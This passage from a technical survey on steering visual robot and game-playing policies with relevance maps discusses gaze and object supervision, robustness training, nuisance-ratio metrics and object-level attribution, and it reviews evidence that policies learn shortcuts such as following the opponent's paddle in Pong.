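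$$\mathcal L_{\text{causal}}=\sum\big\|f(x,y')-c(x,y)\big\|^2,$$

where $x$ is the state of the robot's own joints and gripper. In use, the robot needs no markers or instructions.

In the first phase, the policy cannot depend on pixels it never receives. The second phase can lose this guarantee. In the toy game, $f$ receives only the ball and learns the feature $b$. The encoder $c$ must then produce $b$ from the full screen, and $0.2b+0.8e$ does this perfectly as long as $e=b$. To break such correlations, Dai and colleagues can add "play data", images of new arrangements with the relevant objects indicated but no demonstrated actions. These are easier to collect than demonstrations, and for the toy game a few screens on which the paddle lags behind the ball would be enough. In two of their three simulated tasks, they collected as much play data as demonstrations, so the play data may account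 for a good part of CIVIL's robustness.

In one of those tasks, a robot had to pick up a red block that was always on the left or right of the table in training. After 120 demonstrations, the robot trained with CIVIL almost always picked it up from the middle too, while every other method succeeded less than 20% of the time. Each result is an average over ten training runs, with 100 test arrangements per run. Dai and colleagues also trained policies on a real robot for four kitchen tasks, using 10 or 20 demonstrations per task. A distracting object was correlated with the target in training but not in the tests. CIVIL outperformed an object-based method and a language-conditioned one over three training runs, with 9 to 40 test arrangements per task.

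Dai and colleagues ran a user study to test whether indicating objects is worth the demonstrator's time. Ten people each had five minutes to teach a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine, once with markers and speech and once without. They gave about 9 demonstrations with markers and speech and 11 without. The researchers then trained each method on seven minutes of the pooled data and tested it three times in each of nine arrangements. CIVIL took the cup to the machine in more than 77% of trials, and plain cloning did so in about 40%. Because the time was fixed, the comparison accounts for the time people spent giving CIVIL its extra information. The study was small, though, and eight of the ten participants had interacted with robots before.

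### Language models and moments of contact

Other methods don't need people to mark what is relevant. *AutoFocus-IL* (Gong, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to describe a demonstration and list the objects in it. A detector then tracks the objects, and whenever the set of visible objects changes, the vision-language model selects those that matter for the expert's current action. For example, it should select a pedestrian in the road but not one on the pavement. The relevance map has a blurred spot at each selected object, plus wider and fainter spots where the objects were in the last few frames. The training loss penalises activations outside these spots, so *AutoFocus-IL* is one of the matching methods.

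In CARLA, AutoFocus-IL scored 62.4 on routes seen in training and 30.2 on unseen routes, while plain cloning scored 47.8 and 12.2, each over 20 test drives. AutoFocus-IL also did slightly better than several methods that use human gaze. But when Gong and colleagues left out the spots from earlier frames, its scores fell to 49.8 and 16.0. The language model chose the same objects in both versions, so most of the improvement depended on how the map was drawn.

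They also tested the method on a real robot arm, with 100 training demonstrations and ten trials for each of four settings. The confounded settings have irrelevant objects in the background.

| Task | AutoFocus-IL | Plain cloning | Fisher's exact test, two-sided $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift carrot | 7/10 | 5/10 | 0.65 |
| Lift carrot, confounded | 7/10 | 1/10 | 0.02 |
| Pull pot | 8/10 | 2/10 | 0.02 |
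| Pull pot, confounded | 6/10 | 0/10 | 0.01 |

The last column is not from the paper but follows from its counts. Ten trials per setting can support the claim that AutoFocus-IL is better in the last three settings, but they are too few to estimate precisely how much better. For 7 successes in 10, a 95% confidence interval runs from 40% to 89%, and for 1 in 10, from 2% to 40%. In the first row, the difference could easily be chance. Over all four settings, the totals are 28 of 40 against 8 of 40, a difference unlikely to be due to chance in the trials. The difference could still partly reflect chance in training, because repeated trials of a trained policy do not show how another training run would have turned out. On the robot, Gong and colleagues compared the method only with plain cloning, so this experiment can't show whether the content of the map was responsible.

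*A3-VLA* (2026) derives its map from the demonstration itself. An object that a robot manipulates usually stays still until the robot touches it, and then moves. The method finds the moment of contact from signals such as the state of the gripper, selects the patches that changed little before it and a lot after it, and uses a segmentation model to follow them through the recording. The main loss sets a floor on attention:

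$$\mathcal L_{l2i}=\Big[\max\Big(0,\;\eta-\sum_{j\in C}S_j\Big)\Big]^2,$$

where $C$ is the set of target patches, $S_j$ the attention from the instruction to patch $j$, and $\eta=0.25$. A similar loss links the robot's state to the patches that show the robot, and a third loss brings the features of the target closer to those of the instruction.

The table gives average success rates for each base model alone and with the added losses. VLABench has five groups of simulated tasks with 50 trials each, RoboTwin has four simulated tasks with 100 trials each, and the real-robot test has five kitchen tasks with 20 trials each.

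| Base model | VLABench | RoboTwin | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$ | 47% → 64% | 42% → 52% | 55% → 76% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 16% → 40% | 20% → 27% | not tested |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 41% → 67% | 58% → 65% | 62% (base model only) |

The largest gain on the real robot was in choosing the bottle named in the instruction, where $\pi_0$ improved from 25% to 75%. This suggests that the added losses help the model connect words to objects. Unfamiliar textures still reduced the success of $\pi_{0.5}$ on VLABench, from 41% to 18% without the added losses and from 67% to 42% with them.

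Contact is an easy-to-obtain and fairly reliable sign of relevance, but it misses things that matter without being touched. In one of CIVIL's simulated tasks, the robot has to open a drawer if a light bulb is on and move a sliding door if it is off. A contact-based map would mark the drawer or the door and leave out the bulb. The attention floor limits the harm because three quarters of the attention can still go anywhere, but for the same reason the floor does little to stop a policy from also relying on a spurious cue.

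### Whether the map has to be right

These results show that training with a map can improve a policy, but they do not yet show that it works by directing the policy to the right regions. An additional loss can also help by reducing overfitting. In *A Negative Case Analysis of Visual Grounding Methods for VQA* (2020), Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan tested whether the choice of regions mattered in visual question answering, where a network answers questions about images. Two earlier methods had used human attention maps to make networks look at the relevant parts of the image, with large gains on a benchmark where the common answers differ between training and test. Random and irrelevant cues produced similar gains. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra losses had mainly stopped the networks from learning which answers were common, and they came close to the best results with a simple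 penalty that used no maps.

The natural control is to train the policy with shuffled maps, such as gaze from another moment or another demonstration. Shuffled maps are as sharp as the real ones and cover similar parts of the screen, but do not mark what matters in the current image. None of the policy experiments above includes this control. Biswas, Banayeeanzade, Gong and their colleagues compare their methods with other methods or with training that omits the map. Dai and colleagues do not report training CIVIL with markers on random objects. *A3-VLA* removes its losses one at a time, which shows that each loss helps but not that the regions have to be correct.

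The two gaze papers on VLAs also report results with other maps. The table gives the success rates, which Pani and colleagues measured on six real tasks and Pani and Yang measured on the spatial part of LIBERO.

| Target for attention | Pani and colleagues | Pani and Yang |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.5% | 85.9% |
| Uniform over all patches | 49.5% | 57.1% |
| Centre of the image | 55.5% | not tested |
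| Gaze predicted from single images | not tested | 86.3% |
| Gaze predicted from video | 67.2% | 95.5% |
| Recorded gaze | 73.5% | not tested |

These results show that not every attention loss helps, since the uniform map did serious harm. But a uniform map is a weak control, because it trains the model to spread its attention over everything. The better evidence is that gaze predicted from single images, which does form a structured map, brought almost no improvement. The content of the map therefore most likely matters, although a shuffled map would be a fairer test. However, more than half of the total gain in Pani and Yang's comparison came from one of the ten tasks, picking up a bowl next to a plate, where success rose from 50% to 100%, and even the uniform map reached 70.7% on that task.

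When Pani and colleagues could not transfer a gaze point to a wrist camera, they used the centre of that camera's image instead. They did this for 29% of points on the right wrist camera and 21% on the left. A centre map on its own made the policy worse, so better transfer might improve their results.

Of the methods compared with GABRIL, OREO is the closest to using a random map, since it hides randomly chosen objects during training and uses no gaze. In the normal Atari games, both methods improved on behavior cloning by 13.0%. In the confounded games, which had a spurious cue added, GABRIL improved on it by 27.1% and OREO by 11.3%. Using people's gaze therefore worked better than hiding random objects only in the games with an added cue.

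### Gradient penalties and robustness training

A relevance map can also constrain a policy's dependence without blurring anything. One computes the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel and penalises it outside the map:

$$\lambda\,\Big\|(1-g)\odot\frac{\partial \pi(o)}{\partial o}\Big\|^2.$$

Unlike a loss on activations, this penalty measures how the pixels affect the output, but only for tiny changes. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, a 2023 paper by Heo, Piratla and colleagues on image classifiers, shows that this is not enough, because a zero gradient at the training points does not guarantee that the output is insensitive to the pixels at other points.

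A version of the toy policy also receives the background brightness $q$, which is 0.5 throughout training, and computes $b+\max(q-0.6,\,0)$. The output's slope with respect to $q$ is zero on every training image, so the penalty is zero. When $q$ is 0.9, the policy misses the ball by 0.3.

The penalty does give a guarantee if the network is smooth enough. If the slope is zero at $q=0.5$ and changes at a rate of at most $K$, then a shift of $d$ in brightness changes the output by at most $Kd^2/2$. To guarantee a change of at most 0.02 for a shift of 0.4, $K$ must be at most 0.25. But the usual ways of smoothing a network, such as penalising large weights, also smooth its response to the relevant inputs. A policy may need to react sharply to the ball, for example when the ball is about to hit the paddle. Heo and colleagues argue that gradient methods need so much smoothing that they lose accuracy.

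They propose to treat the map as a description of the changes that the network should withstand. Training then minimises the ordinary loss together with the worst loss that any allowed change to the irrelevant pixels can cause:

$$\mathcal L\big(\pi(o),a\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\kappa}\mathcal L\big(\pi(o+(1-g)\odot\delta),\,a\big).$$

Here $a$ is the correct output and $\kappa$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel. For the policy $w_bb+w_ee$, with the paddle's height as the irrelevant input and squared error as the loss, the second term is $\beta(w_e\kappa)^2$ when the weights sum to one. This term is zero only at $w_e=0$, so training ends with the perfect player, whereas training with the blur loss could stop at $w_b\approx0.66$.

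Robustness training protects only against changes no larger than $\kappa$. In the brightness example, any $\kappa$ up to 0.1 leaves the fault undetected. The worst change is also hard to find when there are many irrelevant pixels. Searching along the gradient may miss it, which makes the network look more robust than it is. Interval bound propagation calculates a range that must contain every possible output, so it always includes the effect of the worst change. But in deep networks the range becomes so wide that training also penalises harmless behaviour. Heo and colleagues got their best results by combining robustness training with a gradient penalty, which reduces the weaknesses of each but doesn't remove them.

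These limits are especially serious for visual policies, because moving a paddle on a black screen turns some pixels from white to black and others from black to white. To cover this, $\kappa$ has to span the whole range of pixel values, so the allowed changes include every possible picture outside the map. Blurring and blacking out avoid the search by testing one replacement per image, but they give no information about the other replacements.

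## The assumption about what a visual policy should look at

Gaze losses, gradient penalties and robustness training all need someone to decide which pixels a policy should ignore. Bertoin and colleagues acknowledge an "anthropomorphic point of view" in attribution maps but don't elaborate on it. Work in this area tends to combine several claims, any of which could be false on its own. Three of them are that what matters for an action sits in particular regions of the image, that these are the regions a person would name, and that they stay the same throughout a task. Two others are that a policy that relies on the right region also uses the right property of it, such as a block's position and not its colour, and that the background is never informative.

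Researchers often say openly that a policy should ignore the background. Bertoin and colleagues want this even when the background correlates with progress in the task. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) trains a robot to pass a cube from one arm to the other, on the premise that only the cube's shape and location should affect the next action.

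### Robot, task objects and nuisance

*Embodied Interpretability*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, writes the assumption down most fully. It divides the patches of an image into three groups:

- action-critical patches, which show the robot's arm and gripper;
- support patches, which show the task's objects and the surfaces it needs, such as a table or rack;
- nuisance patches, which show things that don't physically interact with the task, such as wall colours, reflections and distractor objects.

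The conference's summary of *Embodied Interpretability* also counts shadows and textures among the distracting details. If $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy, the paper states that

$$\pi^*(a\mid o)=\pi^*(a\mid o_{\text{act}},\,o_{\text{sup}}),$$

so that once one has the robot and support patches, the rest of the image adds nothing about the right action. The paper calls this a proposition, but it is really an assumption about the expert. Any dependence of a trained policy on nuisance patches then counts as a "causal hallucination".

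The assumption is more plausible for objects than for pixels. If a policy is given the exact three-dimensional positions of the arm, the cup and the table, a shadow adds no useful information. But a visual policy receives two-dimensional images, and the cup's pixels alone may not determine how high the cup is, so its shadow may help.

### Scoring patches by hiding them at random

To find out which patches a policy depends on, *Embodied Interpretability* computes an Interventional Significance Score (ISS) as follows:

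1. Run the policy on the unaltered image $o$ and record its action.
2. Lay a coarse 7 by 7 grid over the image, keep each cell with probability $p$, and blur the others.
3. Run the policy on this altered image $\tilde o_k$ and record the squared distance between the new action and the original one.
4. Add that distance to the score of every location that the mask hid.
5. Repeat with $N$ masks, then divide each score by $N(1-p)$, the expected number of masks that hide any one location.

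With $m_{k,i}=1$ if mask $k$ keeps location $i$ and 0 if it hides it, the score is

$$S_i=\frac{1}{N(1-p)}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(1-m_{k,i})\,\big\|\pi(\tilde o_k)-\pi(o)\big\|^2.$$

This estimates how far the action moves, on average, when location $i$ is hidden along with a random selection of others.

Leave-one-out gave both the ball and the paddle a score of zero for the policy $\max(b,e)$ at $b=e=0.5$. Hiding many locations at once solves this problem. If hidden inputs count as 0 and $p=0.5$, a mask that hides the ball also hides the paddle half the time, and the aim then falls from 0.5 to 0, a squared change of 0.25. The ball and the paddle therefore each score 0.125. However, a background patch that the policy ignores scores 0.0625, because a quarter of the masks that hide it also hide both objects. The paper points out that this offset doesn't change the ranking of the patches. The offset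 does affect any measure that adds up scores.

In its formal definition, ISS replaces one patch at a time and measures the difference between two probability distributions over actions. For Gaussian distributions with equal, fixed spread, this difference is proportional to the squared distance between their means, which justifies the third step. The justification fails for a policy that might equally well go left or right around an obstacle, which the paper lists as a limitation.

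The method is also too slow for a warning system on a moving robot, though it is fast enough for checking recordings afterwards. Scoring one moment with 100 masks takes 5.18 seconds, compared with 0.079 seconds for an ordinary run of the policy. Hiding each patch separately in all three camera views would take 768 runs per moment instead of 100. The experiments use $p=0.3$. The algorithm defines $p$ as the probability of keeping a cell, so a typical mask blurs 70% of the image, but the table comparing settings calls it the masking ratio, which would mean 30%.

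The Nuisance Mass Ratio (NMR) summarises the map in one number. Let $H_k$ be the highest-scoring $k$% of locations and $\Omega_{\text{nuis}}$ the nuisance region. Then

$$\text{NMR@}k=\frac{|H_k\cap\Omega_{\text{nuis}}|}{|H_k|}.$$

In an image of 100 patches, NMR@10 considers the top ten. If four of them show the arm, three the cup and three the wall, the ratio is 0.3. It stays at 0.3 if the three wall patches score 1 each and the other seven score 9 each, although the wall then has under 5% of the ten patches' total score. (The paper also gives variants that use shares of the total score, which would produce different numbers.)

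Because NMR is a ratio, it also doesn't measure how strongly the policy responds to the image. Masking moved the policy's actions about six times as much on unfamiliar tasks as on familiar ones, but NMR doesn't reflect that difference. NMR isn't corrected for the size of the nuisance region either. If the wall fills 60 of the 100 patches, a random map has an expected NMR of 0.6. In the paper's example of closing a jar, NMR@10 under four kinds of image disturbance ranged from 0.02 to 0.15 for the wrist camera, and from 0.21 to 0.56 for the front and overhead cameras. The policy may use the wrist view better, or the wrist view may contain less background.

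### Whether the nuisance ratio predicts failure

The main experiment fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ on 18 simulated manipulation tasks and tested it on those and 23 new ones, with 25 trials per task for each of five random seeds. Success averaged 59% on the seen tasks and 24% on the unseen ones. Across all tasks and seeds, NMR@10 had a correlation of −0.77 with success, so the policy failed more often on tasks where more of its top patches were nuisance. This was the strongest correlation among five cut-offs from 1% to 20%, though the others were reportedly only slightly weaker. The seeds repeat the same tasks, so the effective sample is closer to 41 than 205. With 41 independent points, a 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.87 to −0.61.

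The paper does not report separate correlations for seen and unseen tasks. Unfamiliar tasks might both lower success and scatter the policy's attributions, so pooling the two groups could produce a correlation even if NMR did not predict success within either group.

The success rates in the paper are enough for a partial answer. The difference between seen and unseen tasks accounts for about 24% of the variance in success across the 41 tasks. If NMR did no more than separate the two groups, its correlation with success could not be stronger than −0.49. To reach −0.77 overall, the correlation that remains after subtracting each group's average must have a size of at least

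$$\sqrt{\frac{0.77^2-0.24}{1-0.24}}\approx 0.68,$$

however much NMR differs between the groups. So the result isn't just an effect of pooling. It could still be strong among the seen tasks, which supply two thirds of the remaining variance in success, and weak among the unseen ones, where a prediction of failure would be most useful.

Task difficulty is harder to rule out. The policy never succeeded at three of the seen tasks: putting a ring on a peg, cups on a holder and shapes in a sorter. These tasks need precision, and their small targets leave more of the image to count as nuisance, which may raise NMR regardless of what the policy relies on. Comparing several policies on the same task would remove this confound, but the paper tests only one.

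The paper also compares ISS with attention scores. It alters nuisance regions in 1,000 episodes and correlates the change in each map with the change in the policy's action. Across three kinds of alteration, the correlations were 0.64 to 0.78 for ISS, 0.49 to 0.64 for attention, and 0.33 to 0.47 for the size of each patch's embedding. ISS had an advantage because it is built from changes in the action. The attention scores came from the image encoder, which runs before the model combines the image with the instruction, so they could not depend on the task. Attention from a later layer would have been a fairer comparison.

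All of this takes the nuisance region as given. The simulator supplies exact outlines of every object, but on a real robot a segmentation model has to find them, and according to the paper, segmentation errors carry over into NMR. Even with perfect outlines, it would still be unclear whether the policy should ignore everything inside the nuisance region.

### Shadows, walls and the robot's own arm

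A shadow can be the best available cue to height. If a camera looks straight down at a needle and the light falls at 45 degrees, a tip 2 mm above the surface has its shadow 2 mm to the side, and the two meet on contact. The tip's pixels look nearly the same at any height. The height information is in the distance between the tip and its shadow, so neither region contains it alone.

Kim, He and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomously Navigating a Surgical Tool Inside the Eye by Learning from Demonstration*, propose the tool's shadow as a cue for height in eye surgery. They trained networks to guide a needle to a chosen point on the retina of a rubber eye, using one microscope camera. In unfamiliar conditions, their better network missed the target by 0.137 mm on average. But they measured only sideways error, and a force sensor stopped the needle on contact, so the figure is not evidence that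 the network judged height from the shadow. They did not test this by removing the shadow.

Edited images of road scenes provide more direct evidence that networks use shadows. In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) pasted a fridge and a dog into street scenes, and a network that estimates distances treated both as flat road. Once they added a dark shadow underneath, the network detected the dog and the lower part of the fridge. The network isn't a policy, but a car that relied on it would brake for the fridge partly because of the shadow.

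A policy that used the needle's shadow correctly would have a high NMR. It would also do badly on Liu and colleagues' score if they treated erasing the shadow as a null edit on the grounds that the needle itself had not moved. But a policy that uses the shadow to judge height has to change its action when the shadow disappears.

A robot can similarly use static surroundings to infer where its camera is. Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, trained imitation policies on six simulated tasks with varying camera positions. In the fixed version of each task, the robot always stood in the same place relative to the table and floor. In the randomised version its place varied, so the policy could no longer use the table and floor to infer the camera's position relative to the robot. A standard policy did worse in the randomised version of all six tasks. Giving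 it the camera's position as an input helped in both versions, but more in the randomised one.

This fits their explanation that policies infer the camera's position from the surroundings, although randomised scenes may be harder for other reasons too. Relying on the surroundings would be sound for a robot bolted to a factory floor, but would fail for one that people wheel from room to room.

The robot's arm presents the opposite problem, because the partition always counts reliance on it as legitimate. A policy that has memorised a demonstration could infer from the arm's pose how far through the demonstration it is and replay the next movement, wherever the cup is. Its top patches would all be on the arm, so its NMR would be zero.

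Good evidence for this failure comes from policies that receive the arm's pose as numbers. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) compared robot policies with and without these readings, and found that the policies with them overfitted to the training trajectories. Removing the readings raised average success in real tasks from 0% to 85% when the height changed, and from 6% to 64% when positions changed horizontally. Camera images that show the whole arm contain much of the same information.

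Some researchers therefore treat the gripper as a nuisance. *Cloak* (2026) covers it in the wrist camera's image so that the policy can work with a different gripper. *Giving Robots a Hand* (2023) also hides the gripper, and explains that a policy can still recognise a lifted object from other signs, such as the shadow forming underneath it. But it gives the policy the grasp state as a separate input, because the policy might otherwise be unable to tell whether it is already holding something.

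### When the relevant object or property changes

A robot that puts an object in a container needs to find the object first and the container later. Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters, When?*, tested how a policy's mistakes differ between these phases. They trained ACT, an imitation policy, on 100 simulated demonstrations without distractors, and it succeeded in 99.7% of trials in similar scenes. With three extra objects in the target's colour, it picked up the right object in only 39.2% of trials, but after a correct pick it completed the task about 90% of the time. With two extra containers of the right shape, it picked correctly in 97.5% of trials, but it placed the object correctly in only 33.9% of the trials where it had lifted the object.

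The policy evidently chose objects mainly by colour and containers mainly by shape, at least among these items, though the experiment did not test every combination of colour and shape. In a scene without distractors, a saliency map could mark the right object at every moment without revealing this weakness.

Insensitivity to distractors was not enough for success either. Chavan and colleagues trained a second policy on images with distractors pasted in. Distractors then changed its internal state during placement by only 0.001 on their measure, compared with 0.199 for the original policy, yet it correctly placed only 66.3% of the objects it lifted. A third policy also received attention training and a picture of the current target. Distractors changed its internal state more, by 0.013, but it correctly placed every object it lifted, and its internal state separated left from right container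 positions more clearly. The comparison is uneven because the third policy had extra information, but it is still a reason not to treat a low nuisance score as the goal, since a policy can learn to ignore distractors without learning where the container is.

The relevant parts of an image can also change while the image stays the same. *Resolving State-Representation Mismatch* (2026) studies a planner that receives one fixed image and updates an internal state after each action it chooses. In a task of moving a printer to a table, the attribution falls on the printer and the way to it until the planner chooses to pick the printer up, then moves to the table. A relevance map computed from the image alone could not represent this change. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) found a shift between whole inputs in one group of simulated tasks, where the wrist camera contributed most early on and the robot's joint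 readings became more important later.

The distance network of van Dijk and de Croon depends on the right object for an unexpected reason. They pasted cars into street scenes and varied their size and vertical position separately. Moving a car up or down changed its estimated distance, but changing only its size had no effect. The network apparently relies on a rule that holds on flat ground. If the camera is at height $Y$, its focal length is $f$ pixels, and the car's base is $y$ pixels below the horizon at the centre of the image, the distance is

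$$Z=\frac{fY}{y}.$$

With $f=700$ and $Y=1.5$ m, a car 70 pixels below the centre is 15 m away. If the camera tilts so that the car appears 10 pixels higher, the same formula gives 17.5 m. The network only partly corrected for such tilts. A map of important regions would presumably mark the car whether the network used its size or its position, but only a network that relies on position would misjudge the distance when the camera tilts.

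### Human and machine attention

If people's gaze marked what a task requires, successful agents should come to depend on the same regions. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared human gaze with the agents' blur maps in six Atari games. The agents reached situations that expert players avoid, so a network trained on experts' eye movements predicted where a person would look in them.

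The average correlation between agents' maps and predicted human gaze rose from 0.17 before training to 0.32 after it. Maps from agents that differed only in their random seed were much more alike, with a correlation of 0.92. Some of the mismatch between the maps and human gaze may be due to the gaze predictor, whose correlation with recorded gaze was 0.56.

More human-like maps were associated with higher scores. The correlation during training averaged 0.81, but training improves both, so one need not cause the other. Comparing agents trained with different algorithms avoids this problem, and the correlation there averaged 0.63 over five games. This supports using human gaze as a rough guide to what a policy should look at, and is consistent with the gains from gaze supervision.

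Agents' focus also differed from human gaze in ways that depended on the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. When Guo and colleagues set it to 0.9, the Breakout agent depended mostly on the ball. At 0.9999, it depended mostly on the display of remaining lives. People rarely look at such displays, because they can remember the number and check it now and then. They also rarely look at the oxygen bar in the submarine game Seaquest, although it matters for survival. The Seaquest agent with a factor of 0.9 was closer to this human pattern, since it depended less on the oxygen bar than the default agent did, and it scored 15% higher.

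An eye tracker also misses peripheral vision. A player can follow an enemy at the edge of the screen without looking directly at it. Guo and colleagues therefore treat gaze as sufficient but not necessary evidence that something is important. They recommend losses that encourage an agent to attend where people look, without penalising it for also attending elsewhere. The attention floor in *A3-VLA* does roughly this, whereas GABRIL's loss also penalises attention to regions where people did not look.

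Even the claim of sufficiency is doubtful, because people look at some places for reasons largely unrelated to the task. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a map that simply favours the centre of the image predicts gaze well, although the models it tested also predicted aspects of gaze that this central tendency does not explain. *CR-Eyes* (2026) compared human players with an Atari agent built to model how people sample the screen. It found systematic differences even after cutting the human games to the length of the agent's.

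People also look at a target before the hand reaches it. *Gaze Prompts* (2026) measured over a thousand grasps and releases by people operating a robot. Their gaze typically settled near the next object 1.7 seconds before the gripper closed, and near the spot where the object would go 0.9 seconds before the gripper opened. If the robot is carrying a cup to a shelf and the operator looks ahead to the shelf, a gaze map gives little weight to the cup, even though the robot still has to keep it level.

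A policy can depend on the right part of the image and still choose the wrong action. Just before losing a life in Ms. Pac-Man, agents' maps resembled human gaze more than usual. In one example, the agent's action depended on the approaching ghost, as a person's would have, but the agent still ran into it.

### Relevance without reference to people

The idea of relevance doesn't require a human observer. One can say that a variable is relevant if the best action depends on it across all the environments in which people intend to use the policy. In symbols, let $P(E)$ be how often environment $E$ occurs and $J_E(\pi)$ the average return of policy $\pi$ in it. The best policy is

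$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_E P(E)\,J_E(\pi),$$

where $\pi$ ranges over policies that receive the same inputs. A variable is relevant if $\pi^*$ depends on it causally. This definition allows relevance to change from moment to moment, and it makes no exception for backgrounds. The needle's shadow is relevant if the light stays where it is and the camera gives no better cue to height.

The toy game shows how much depends on the choice of environments. Suppose the policy sees the ball's height with a typical error $\sigma$, while the opponent's paddle differs from the true height by a typical amount $\tau$. If the errors are independent and average zero, the policy that gives weight $w$ to the ball and $1-w$ to the paddle has an expected squared error of

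$$w^2\sigma^2+(1-w)^2\tau^2,\qquad\text{smallest at}\qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}.$$

Against a perfect opponent, $\tau=0$ and the best weight on the ball is zero. The policy should follow only the paddle, because the paddle indicates the ball's height more precisely than the blurry ball does. Against opponents with $\tau=0.2$, and with $\sigma=0.05$, the best weight on the ball is 0.94. Following only the paddle is therefore optimal against the perfect opponent but a serious error against these opponents.

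So the definition first requires someone to name the environments and say how common each is. This is also a human judgement, but about how the policy will be used instead of where it should look. The choice can greatly change how two policies compare. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026), the VLAs $\pi_{0.5}$ and X-VLA succeeded in 98.2% and 97.8% of trials under standard conditions, but their success rates differed by 67.3 percentage points under another specified set of conditions.

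One also has to know the best action in each environment, which is usually what training was supposed to find. Demonstrations from a good expert can substitute for this knowledge. *TransMASK* (2026) uses them to separate task information from nuisance information. If something varies while the expert's action stays the same, the policy probably doesn't need it. This requires no gaze data, but it works only for things that vary independently in the demonstrations. For example, a perfect opponent's paddle never moves without the ball, so the demonstrations can't separate the two.

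What a policy should look at also depends on its other inputs. A policy needs the floor less if it receives the camera's position, and shadows less if it has a depth sensor. There may also be more than one right answer. When $b=e$ in every intended environment and the policy observes both exactly, following the ball and following the paddle work equally well, so neither is necessary.

Researchers can test whether a task needs a cue by removing the cue from both training and testing and checking whether success falls. *Shadow* (2025), a paper on transferring policies between robots, replaced the robot's pixels with a plain silhouette. Success on three real tasks was 92%, 70% and 98% with ordinary images, and 92%, 76% and 100% with silhouettes. These tasks therefore didn't require the arm's colour and texture, but the silhouette still showed the arm's position, so the experiment doesn't show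 that a policy could do without seeing the arm.

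## Attribution to objects

Attribution to objects treats objects as the variables and edits them while leaving the rest of the scene unchanged. For example, one can replace a robot arm with a silhouette, or remove, move or recolour the opponent's paddle in Pong. Unlike blurring a patch, such an edit can produce an image that might occur in the environment. Because there are far fewer objects than pixels, it is usually feasible to test every object, and often every pair.

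The procedure has four steps:

1. List the objects in the scene and their properties, such as position, size and colour.
2. Choose one property $X$ and a new value $x'$ for it.
3. Make the change in the simulator's internal state and let the simulator draw the new image. Without a simulator, edit the image or move the real object.
4. Run the policy on both images and compare the actions.

If $z$ is the simulator's state, $g$ the function that draws it, and $d$ a measure of the difference between two actions, the effect is

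$$\Delta_X=d\big(\pi(g(z)),\,\pi(g(z[X:=x']))\big).$$

Policies for Atari games usually receive the latest four frames, so the edit has to appear in all of them. If the edit moves the ball only in the last frame, it changes the ball's apparent speed as well as its position.

Editing the simulator can require finding out which part of its memory controls an object. The source code of the Atari games is not public, so *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2024) changes objects by overwriting the console's memory during play. In Pong, for example, two memory cells hold the height of the opponent's paddle. The game restores one of them at the next time step, so only overwriting the other moves the paddle.

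### Masked objects and generated frames

An early version of this idea only removed objects. Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018), in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made a small template picture of each kind of object by hand and slid it across the screen to find matches. They then painted over one object at a time in the background colour. If $s_o$ is the screen without object $o$, the object's score is

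$$w_o=Q(s,a)-Q(s_o,a),$$

where $a$ is the action the agent chose on the full screen. A positive score marks a "good" object, whose removal lowers the predicted return, and a negative score marks a "bad" one. A screen with ten objects takes only eleven runs of the network.

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, tested whether people could read object maps. Forty participants watched short clips of Ms. Pac-Man and judged whether three frames of an object map came from the same clip. They could get some information from the maps, but not much. They were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and improved from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second.

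The score can mark an object that has no effect on the agent's choice, as can SGQN's maps, which also come from a Q-function. If a ghost lowers the expected return of every action by 20, it gets a score of −20, although the agent would act the same without it. A score that measured how much the ghost changes the gap in expected return between two actions would correctly be zero. Because the method only removes objects, it also can't distinguish a policy that uses an object's position from one that uses its colour.

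Olson and colleagues later started instead from an action the agent did not take and used a generative network to produce a similar frame in which the agent would take it. If an enemy is further left in the new frame, its position may have affected the agent's choice. These counterfactual frames can suggest edits that nobody had thought of. But the network may change several objects at once, and then each must still be tested separately.

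### The Pong shortcut

The toy policy that follows the opponent's paddle has a real counterpart, which was discovered using agents whose decisions people can read. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* introduced these agents, called SCoBots. A SCoBot receives a list of objects and their properties, and fixed formulas compute relations between them, such as distances. A small neural network learns to play from these numbers, and a decision tree then learns to copy the network. The tree chooses each action through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a flag is more than 15 pixels away.

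In Pong, the tests mainly concerned the vertical distance between the two paddles, and the agent largely ignored the ball. The opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay, and their heights had a correlation of 0.996 over 100,000 frames of random play. The ball also flickers, so the paddle may be the more reliable signal. This resembles the case where a policy with a blurry view of the ball does best against a perfect opponent by following the paddle alone.

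The tree explains only the SCoBot. To test whether ordinary convolutional agents had the same problem, the researchers ran both types on a version of Pong in which the opponent was invisible but still playing. Both fell to the level of random play. The rules and the opponent's moves were unchanged, so the missing paddle must have caused the drop. But the agents may have failed only because a screen with one paddle was unfamiliar.

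A second edited game addresses this objection. In "lazy enemy" Pong, the opponent stays visible but stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back. A game ends when one side has 21 points, and the score is the agent's points minus the opponent's. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, scored 16.0 in normal Pong and −12.6 in the lazy version. Agents trained on the lazy version scored 18.1 in it, so the edit had not made the game harder to learn.

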